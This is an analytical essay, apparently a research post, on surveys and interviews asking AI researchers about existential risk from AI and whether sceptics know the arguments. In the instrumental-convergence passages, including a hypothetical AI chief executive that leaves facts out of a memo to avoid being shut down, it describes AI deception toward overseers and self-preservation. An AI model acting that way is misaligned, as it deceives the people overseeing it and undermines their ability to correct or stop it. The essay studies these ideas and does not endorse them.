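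In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave AI researchers a summary of Russell's version of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who read it, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

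Researchers were more sceptical about power-seeking. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance, while 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. So if researchers doubt one danger premise more than the others, it is probably instrumental convergence. This evidence is indirect, because a researcher could accept instrumental convergence and still expect developers to prevent power-seeking.

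### Do researchers make up their answers on the spot?

In 2023 AI Impacts assigned the three versions of the extinction question at random:

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

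The second version received higher answers on average, even though it describes only one way the first could come true and so cannot be more probable. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the smaller 2022 survey produced a gap in the same direction. Perhaps the words "inability to control" make the disaster seem more likely by helping people imagine how it could happen. They would not have this effect on someone who had already worked out an overall probability.

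Almost every respondent also answered a fourth question, which asked them to suppose that machines outperform humans at every task and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the first wording. One would expect a higher figure, because the fourth question assumes that AI is already very capable, and it is hard to see how AI could end human control of the future without being so. In the online discussion *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a reader suggested that such answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. That may be true of a few respondents, but a more likely reason is that people assign less probability to each outcome when they have to divide a fixed total.

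Forecasts of dates vary far more. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they instead named years and asked for the probability, the typical forecast reached 50% at 34 years away. Asking about the automation of every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116. By December 2024 the gap between tasks and occupations had narrowed to 56 years, and the researchers still could not fully explain it.

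Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others that found the most extreme wording effect, though among college graduates rather than AI researchers. Participants who first saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those of participants who gave a percentage. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once. She adds that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5.

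Her second point is persuasive, but it only shows that people who answer 5% don't mean a much smaller number. They may still have had no figure in mind until she asked for one. Some experts give no figure when they are allowed not to. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some thought the risk low, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, and a third group replied that nobody knows enough to estimate it. In an AI Impacts survey, people in this last group would have to give a number or skip the question, and almost nobody skips it.

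Stable averages across surveys don't show that individual researchers have settled views. The median answer on the intelligence explosion argument stayed in the same band for seven years, and the mean answer on extinction hardly moved between 2022 and 2023. But if thousands of people improvise answers from similar background impressions, two samples of them will also have similar averages. To find out whether their views are settled, the same researchers would have to be asked again some months later.

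Researchers who improvise a number may still have a real attitude behind it. A researcher may have believed for years that the danger is small but not absurd, and answer 3% one day and 10% another. Changing the wording of the extinction question moved the mean by only a few percentage points, which is consistent with this. So the surveys are good evidence that most researchers don't regard the risk as negligible, but they don't reliably show that researchers put it closer to 10% than 5%.

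### Why an open question gives a different picture

In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This seems to contradict a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and each side could quote the figure it prefers.

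The two surveys measure different things. An open question about a researcher's main worry gets a single answer, whichever comes to mind first. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance may still name misinformation, because she sees it every day and feels sure it does harm. A closed question asks everyone about catastrophe, including people who would never have raised it, but asks only for its probability.

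AI Impacts found a similar contrast. In December 2024 it listed scenarios and asked researchers how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 83% said "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Even in the survey that critics accuse of exaggerating the danger, existential risk ranks well down the list. The difference between 46% and 3% comes largely from the format, since AI Impacts let respondents mark as many scenarios as they liked, though the two samples also differ.

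AI Impacts criticises the University College London survey for its 4% response rate and for leaving out about 20% of the completed questionnaires. These complaints are fair, although they come from a rival organisation. The 3% figure is still plausible, because AI Impacts' own results also suggest that few researchers would put existential risk first.

The 3% figure is less useful than it looks for judging whether researchers know the arguments, because those who have never heard them and those who have studied and rejected them will both name some other worry.

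### Which experts one asks

The survey series of AI Impacts began in 2016, by which time an older poll had already shown how much depends on the choice of experts. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent one questionnaire to four groups. They asked each person to suppose that human-level AI would exist one day and to estimate the chance that its long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe. The average answers were:

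- 24% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities;
- 18% among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI;
- 8% among the 100 most-cited AI authors;
- 6% among members of the Greek association for AI.

The overall average was as high as 18% only because 115 of the 170 replies came from people at the conferences, who had chosen to attend meetings on this kind of question. The average among the most-cited authors was 8%, which is the figure the World Economic Forum article used. Only 29 replies came from the most-cited authors and 26 from the Greek association, so the exact gaps between groups mean little. The answers are also well over a decade old, and the same people may think differently today.

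Field and colleagues found a more recent example, a split between sceptical academics and company researchers, although 20 of their 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The AI Impacts samples probably include too few company researchers, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to invite. If company researchers do expect faster progress, the AI Impacts medians understate how fast the field as a whole expects progress to be. Forecasts also differed by region in 2023, when respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans eleven years earlier than the others did.

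In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade itself calls the group unrepresentative, because it approached people it knew and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. The interviews show that some well-placed insiders are very worried, but not how common such people are.

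### The same answers, read two ways

Etzioni thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he polled the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a distinction for senior researchers, and 80 of them replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it:

| Answer | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
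| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows to get 92.5%, the share of respondents who placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded from this, in MIT Technology Review, that the experts did not consider it a threat to humanity.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning of the danger as evidence against it. Adding the second and third rows instead shows that 75% of the Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive at some point, which is the first premise in the case for existential risk.

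Dafoe and Russell were right about this, but their reading also has limits, because a Fellow could expect superintelligence to come one day without thinking it would be dangerous. The only Fellows whose answers clearly conflict with the case are the 25% who said "never", about 20 people, and Etzioni did not ask them why. Some may have thought superintelligence impossible, and others that people would give up or destroy themselves first.

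The same ambiguity affects newer polls. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. These figures support both the claim that nearly two-thirds of researchers consider the danger plausible and the claim that most don't find it very plausible. Playtech's headline finding is that almost 40% want to slow the development of advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half want to slow or stop it, in what seems to be the same poll. Both can be true if the second figure includes people who want to stop development.

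### Has AI Impacts exaggerated the concern?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that AI Impacts, by asking researchers for a probability of extinction, promotes the idea that AI might cause it. The article also points to the organisation's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Other critics object that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the far future, so asking them for forecasts makes guesswork seem scientific.

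Critics of these surveys worry most that people who already fear AI are more willing to answer. With a response rate of 10%, this could affect the results a great deal. About 760 people are known to have put the risk at 10% or more in December 2024, under 4% of those AI Impacts invited. The claim that half of AI researchers hold this view assumes that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did.

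Grace gives several reasons to think that they do. The invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress and doesn't mention risk. AI Impacts pays respondents $50, which should attract people with no interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Grace calculates that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the true median would still be 5%. In 2022 she varied the logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The response rate hardly changed, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

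Her best evidence is that the median in 2023 was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote their view of it, so activists probably didn't produce the headline figure. There could still be a milder bias if people who find speculation about the future silly delete the email. Some such people exist. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only twelve replied, but two of them said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research.

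Other biases may push the answers in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In 2023, people educated in Asia were less likely than others to reply but gave higher estimates of the risk. The size of the bias is still unknown. To measure it, Grace proposes paying some researchers far more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently.

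On funding, Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone in particular. Much of the money goes to respondents, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for a funder's sake. This is reasonable, but readers can inspect the questions instead of relying on her motives. Half the respondents in 2023 considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

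The complaint about framing is partly right. Someone who has never thought about extinction will hesitate to answer 0% when asked for a probability, since the question implies that the possibility is worth considering. Grace also concedes that the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers more than extinction, and that respondents' written comments suggest many have other disasters in mind. Headlines about the chance that AI will kill everyone therefore overstate what researchers have said. But Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds than her critics assume. She argues that they disproved the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, not that their forecasts are reliable. The wording effects are too small to undermine her argument.

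### What the answers leave unknown about familiarity

None of these surveys tested whether researchers could restate the case for existential risk, so the results don't show whether someone who answers 1% has found a flaw in that case or has never heard it.

High estimates are equally hard to interpret. A researcher may answer 20% because she has read Bostrom and agrees with him. Another may give the same answer because she is thinking of engineered viruses or of dictators with AI-controlled police, neither of which requires a system to pursue goals of its own. An estimate above 10% therefore does not show that a researcher knows the arguments and accepts them.

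When the AI Impacts survey mentions an argument, it summarizes it, so a researcher who rates the intelligence explosion argument at 50% may have studied it for years or may have first read it a minute earlier. If many respondents had just learned of it, the median rating measures how plausible a two-sentence summary sounds to an expert. That is relevant to whether hearing the case persuades people, but we cannot tell whether the summary changed any minds without knowing what the same researchers thought beforehand.

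Many AI researchers, in turn, attribute people's worries about AI to unfamiliarity with AI research. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so they may have been thinking of the general public and not of Russell or Bostrom. AI Impacts has never checked what the researchers themselves know about the reasons for worrying. Its closest question asks how much thought they have given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which a person can think about for a long time without reading the arguments.

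## Whether sceptical researchers know the arguments less well

If experts doubt the dangers of superintelligence mainly because they don't know the arguments, sceptics should know those arguments less well than worried experts do. Field tested this by asking AI experts what they believed and which ideas they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded Field's study.

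### What the respondents knew

Field asked people to rate their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Some of the terms need explaining:

- Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.
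- Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data.
- A Markov random field is a statistical model of how neighbouring variables, such as the pixels in an image, depend on one another.

The table shows how many people had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea, from least to best known | Area | All respondents | Academics |
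|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| The alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

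Of the AI researchers surveyed, 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21% said the same of instrumental convergence. Field's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. At least 37% had heard of it, and the full share is higher because the other 63% includes an unknown number who had heard the term but knew no more.

Even so, most of these experts reported knowing little or nothing about an idea that the case for existential risk depends on. That fits the unfamiliarity explanation but doesn't establish it, because the doubters would also have to be the ones who don't know the idea.

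### Do the doubters know less?

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. One was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 43% agreed. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less with that statement. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

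The link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, although Field's conclusion describes it as strong. Differences in familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and with 111 respondents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Field also had twenty pairs to choose from, since there were four safety terms and five key beliefs, and chance alone would make about one pair look statistically significant.

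Some of the differences in percentages look larger. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Of the people familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

Of the roughly 26 respondents who knew scalable oversight, 15%, or four people, thought we can always turn AI off. About 39 respondents held that belief in total, so about 10% of them knew the concept, compared with about 31% of everyone else. We would expect a gap in this direction if unfamiliarity explained the scepticism. But more than two-thirds of the people who didn't share the sceptical belief were also unfamiliar with scalable oversight, so most of them must have had some reason for their caution other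 than knowing the concept.

### Seven people

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of this pattern. The percentages that Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, presumably because some respondents left before answering that question. The safety researchers' average ratings are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them. Their opinions differed sharply from everyone else's on most of the statements (1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree"):

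| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

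People who work on AI safety know its vocabulary because they use it every day. Suppose that the seven rate their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, and that everyone else averages 1.1. Suppose also that *within* each group, knowing the term is unrelated to thinking the risks overstated. The whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.2, close to the one Field found, because the seven would be far from the rest on both measures. These familiarity scores are guesses, but they fit his published percentages.

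The scalable oversight result shrinks in the same way. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is so low that none of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew the concept, then four of the other 19 people who knew it agreed, or 21%, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. People who knew the concept were still less likely to agree, but with only 19 of them the difference could be due to chance.

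The safety researchers' answers should count, since they are experts who know the arguments and find them convincing. But they had already chosen to work on AI safety when Field recruited them, so we can't tell from their answers whether learning the arguments made them worried or they learned the arguments because they were already worried. For the dispute about sceptics, the more useful comparison is among the ordinary academics and engineers, some of whom have read about AI risk and some of whom haven't. Field's paper doesn't recalculate the correlation for this group alone, though that would be easy to do.

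### Knowing the word and knowing the argument

Field measured whether people recognised terms and how well they thought they knew them. Both can differ from how well people understand an argument. Someone can understand that a machine with a job to do has a reason to avoid being switched off without having heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". In Field's survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but only 37% said they knew at least a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14% of the sample expected such drives without knowing the technical name for the argument.

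Agreeing with that statement doesn't show that someone understands the argument either. Its claim that the drives will emerge "spontaneously" is closer to a film plot in which a machine wakes up and wants to live than to the actual argument. A careful reader of Bostrom might therefore hesitate to agree, while someone who has only seen *The Terminator* might choose "strongly agree".

This may be why the groups differ so little on self-preservation. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35, the smallest gap between them in the table. If most sceptical experts were sceptical because they did not know about instrumental convergence, one would expect the groups to differ most over the claim the term describes. Instead, they differ far more over whether people could switch off a misbehaving system and whether the risks are overstated.

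Recognising a term can be an unreliable test of whether someone knows the idea behind it. About 43% of respondents had never heard of the machine-learning term "empirical risk minimisation" or had only heard of it. Yet anyone who trains a neural network in the usual way, by adjusting it to reduce its average error on a set of examples, is doing empirical risk minimisation. These experts know the practice under another name, and some of them may know the arguments about AI risk in the same way.

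Some respondents may also have overstated their knowledge. Someone who picked up a distorted version of "instrumental convergence" from a social-media dispute could have reported knowing it fairly well. Field could not detect this because he asked people to rate their own knowledge.

### Ignorance on both sides

Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning than the others. The safety researchers did worse on the harder concepts, such as Markov random fields. Anyone who discounts a sceptic's doubts because the sceptic doesn't know about instrumental convergence should also discount the fears of a worried person who doesn't know machine learning, at least fears about how training shapes a system's behaviour.

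Neither discount should be large on this evidence. The gap in machine-learning knowledge was small, and a person can know a lot about modern language models without having studied Markov random fields. Field attributes the gap to concerned people thinking about future superintelligent systems and not about the failures of existing ones. This describes their interests fairly, but a critic could reply that people who want to predict future systems should know how present ones work.

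Field also treats widespread concern as support for his view that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. I think this concern counts against his view. If 77% were concerned and 63% were barely aware of instrumental convergence, at least 40% must have been both, so people evidently don't need the technical literature to worry. But many of the concerned can't have been very alarmed, as at least 20% of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Some may have had other catastrophes in mind. One respondent complained that people wrongly attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI when it comes from slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality.

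Field reports that the link between how fast people wanted to build artificial general intelligence and their views on the seriousness of the risk was among the strongest in his data. He defined such AI as better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who thought we should build it "soon, but not as fast as possible" gave the statement about turning AI off an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it. He describes two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and concludes that some of the disagreement comes from different conceptions of what AI is. That conclusion is much closer to the dissent explanation than to the unfamiliarity explanation he is usually quoted for.

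### Four short texts

Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent rated the nine statements, spent up to five minutes reading one of four texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the alignment problem;
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about technology that mostly concerns technologies other than AI;
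- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk and served as a baseline.

After reading, respondents were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their minds more than the others did.

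This result fits poorly with Field's own explanation. If experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the arguments, a summary by one of the most respected people in their discipline should have some effect. He suggests that people may be defensive and that their views of AI are too settled for a short text to change.

But the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers. If people's ratings before and after reading were fairly similar, as they usually are, a study this size could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if one moved its readers about three-quarters of a point further than the other. That is almost half the distance between the academics and the safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated, and a large effect to expect from five minutes' reading. Respondents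 had also just rated the same statements, and some may have repeated their answers to be consistent. Only Russell's text was chosen for its account of the alignment problem, and no excerpt that short could cover all five premises.

Some of the sceptics had clearly understood what they read. Asked what was implausible about their text, one objected that its authors "extrapolate naively from a graph" and that a trend can plateau. Another compared its reasoning to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict human-level AI. Whether or not these objections succeed, they challenge an inference the text makes. Longer exposure might have more effect, though the people who volunteer for it may be unusual. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the Harvard audience's average estimate of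 the chance of extinction or something similar was 50.5% before the event began.

### Does more thought go with more concern?

AI Impacts has a much larger sample than Field's, and in 2023 it asked everyone how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each answer came with an example:

- very little: "I can't remember thinking about this";
- a little: "It has come up in conversation a few times";
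- a moderate amount: "I read something about it now and again";
- a lot: "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic";
- a great deal: "This has been a particular interest of mine".

Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". A researcher who has formed firm views without reading anything ranks higher on this scale than one who occasionally reads an article.

Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little or very little. If this were right, it would be far better evidence for the unfamiliarity explanation than anything in Field's survey.

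The 71% figure is almost certainly wrong. In the same study, the median answer for extremely bad outcomes among people who had thought more about the subject was only 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The figure doesn't fit the overall results either. It would mean that about 1,000 people in the two groups answered above 10%, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% *or more*. Almost none of the roughly 970 others could then have done so, though most of them had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. The figures for extremely good outcomes also contradict the medians. Perhaps someone mislabelled the table, but it is unchanged in the peer-reviewed version published in 2025. The anonymised data are public, so somebody could correct it.

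The medians are more believable, and they show a much smaller difference:

| Question | Thought more | Thought less |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 9% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 15% | 10% |

People who had thought more about the subject gave a somewhat higher chance of extinction or something similar. The difference of four percentage points is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, since the middle half of answers to the main version of that question spans 19 points. The people who had thought more also considered extremely good outcomes more likely.

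Both surveys therefore weakly support the unfamiliarity explanation. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think more about the subject *because* they are concerned, and the same caution applies to Field's results.

### A better test

A more direct way to find out whether sceptics know the arguments is to ask them to state one. One could ask an expert why a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems might resist being switched off. Someone who knows the argument will answer that the system can't prove theorems while it is off, so staying on serves its goal whether or not it fears death. Someone who knows the idea only from films will say that the system might become conscious or come to hate its makers. The expert can answer correctly without knowing any jargon or agreeing with the argument.

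People who accept the argument should mark the answers without knowing what each writer believes, because otherwise they may be tempted to fail anyone who disagrees with them. In a stricter version, sometimes called an ideological Turing test, sceptics and believers all write the best case they can for the danger, and the markers try to pick out the sceptics. If they can't, the sceptics know the case as well as the believers do. The researchers should then ask each sceptic which step they think fails. An expert who can state the argument and point to a premise they think is faulty disagrees with the argument rather than not knowing it, whatever they scored on a list of terms.

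Worried experts should take the same test on the sceptics' arguments. For instance, they could explain why a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent an intelligence explosion, and sceptics could mark their answers. This would show whether the ignorance that Field found on both sides extends to the arguments themselves.

Such a test would take more work than a tick-box survey. Busy researchers may refuse to write essays, and those who agree could have a chatbot write them, so a live conversation would be safer. A simpler substitute would be a multiple-choice question in a large survey like the one AI Impacts runs. It could ask whether the argument that an AI would try to preserve itself assumes that the AI has consciousness, a survival instinct, hostility to humans or merely a goal. If a survey also asked which terms people recognise, including an invented term would show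 how many claim to know things they don't.

The first prediction would be much better supported than it is now if believers passed far more often than sceptics, and it would fail if both groups passed about equally often. Judging by Field's figures, perhaps few people in either group would pass. Ignorance of the arguments would then be common among AI experts, but it wouldn't explain why they disagree.

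## What informal conversations with researchers show

In a conversation, an interviewer can ask what a puzzling answer means. They can also explain an argument, listen to the expert's objection, reply to it and find out whether the expert has a better one. But interviewers choose whom to talk to and how hard to push, and those who have questioned AI researchers about superintelligence have usually had their own views on it.

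### Early attempts

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who described himself as a transhumanist and a sceptic, began emailing experts about AI. He published their answers on LessWrong, a community blog popular with people who worry about superintelligence. The site's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who replied. They include the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but also the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

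Kruel's final list had six questions. He asked when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better, and whether humans would always matter to scientific progress. He also asked how likely an AI with those human-level skills was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, how important it was to study the risks beforehand, and how likely self-modifying AI was to cause human extinction within a century.

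His email said that he wanted to estimate "academic awareness and perception of risks from AI", but none of the six questions was about what the expert had read, and he offered further material only to people who wanted it. As in the AI Impacts surveys, a reply that put the risk near zero therefore doesn't show whether the expert disagreed with the arguments or didn't know them. The extinction question also concerned AI that is "not provably non-dangerous", a phrase that may have baffled anyone who didn't already think an AI should come with a proof of safety.

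Kruel's readers argued over whether his questions were fair. LessWrong's page on the series at one time called it "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel replied on LessWrong that he had twice asked the community to improve the questions and had changed them both times.

People also drew convenient conclusions from the answers. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute led by one of the respondents, Kristinn Thórisson, wrote in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that his answers and John Laird's had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions". Legg, however, thought that the chance of human-level AI soon leading to extinction might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Kruel's series shows that experts disagreed in 2011, but a list of replies can't show how many experts held each view.

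The economist Robin Hanson, who had once worked in AI research, asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. In 2012 he reported on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that the typical answer was 5 to 10% and that most had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

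Hanson's question shows how an expert can doubt the dangers of superintelligence without having read the arguments for them. A researcher who has watched her field cover a twentieth of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years has a reason to think superintelligence is far off, regardless of Bostrom's arguments about its goals. But Hanson asked only people he happened to meet, and his extrapolation assumes steady progress. He published it in the year AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, set off the deep-learning boom. By December 2024 the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042.

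Holden Karnofsky approached researchers as a funder. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, which gives large grants for work on AI risk. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complaining in part that few impressive people endorsed it. In a 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he explained that he had at first guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to share them. He gave up that guess as he got to know the field better, and concluded that no established discipline had the relevant expertise.

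If Karnofsky was right, many experts were unconcerned because they hadn't given the subject much attention, not because they had a refutation they hadn't shared. That would favour the view that they didn't know the arguments. But he published his conclusion without a record of who said what, so readers can't tell how hard he looked or whom he missed. His position may also have affected what he heard. A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason not to dismiss the funder's interests, and a busy one who thinks the subject is silly may never agree to meet.

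### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked 97 researchers similar questions, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. The project chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and other people recommended the remaining five.

Most of the researchers interviewed were early in their careers. Their average age was about 31, and 38 were PhD students, while only three were full professors. The interviews are therefore better evidence about ordinary researchers than about eminent sceptics such as LeCun or Brooks.

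Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began by asking what excited and worried the researcher and what the world might look like in fifty years. Gates then described an AI that could do any present-day job, such as running a company, and asked whether and when it would exist. Of the 97 researchers, 75% said at some point in the conversation that it would.

The next two arguments were about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to express these wishes mathematically, so the AI may follow the instruction literally rather than do what the owner meant. In the second, people must approve the AI's plans based on a one-page memo. The AI notices that certain facts lead people to shut it down, so it leaves them out of the memo, because it couldn't make a profit if it were shut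 down. This second argument is the one from instrumental convergence, which Gates called "instrumental incentives".

Gates usually explained these arguments before asking whether the researcher had heard of "AI safety" and "AI alignment". In all, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment.

Opinion on both arguments was split, and many researchers were in two minds:

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
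|---|---|---|
| Researchers who gave a response | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Must have done both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

A questionnaire would have recorded one answer from each of these people. Some may have changed their minds as they talked, and others may have accepted part of an argument and rejected the rest. Partial agreement was likely because a single question covered both whether very intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and whether that is dangerous. Someone could easily say yes to the first and no to the second.

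Some researchers also wavered on whether advanced AI would ever exist. Thirty said at some point that it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial.

The classifications are rough. One person, who knew what the study was about, labelled most of the answers without a systematic second check. But 83 researchers agreed to let Gates share their anonymised transcripts, so other people can relabel them.

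### Did the people who knew the term agree more?

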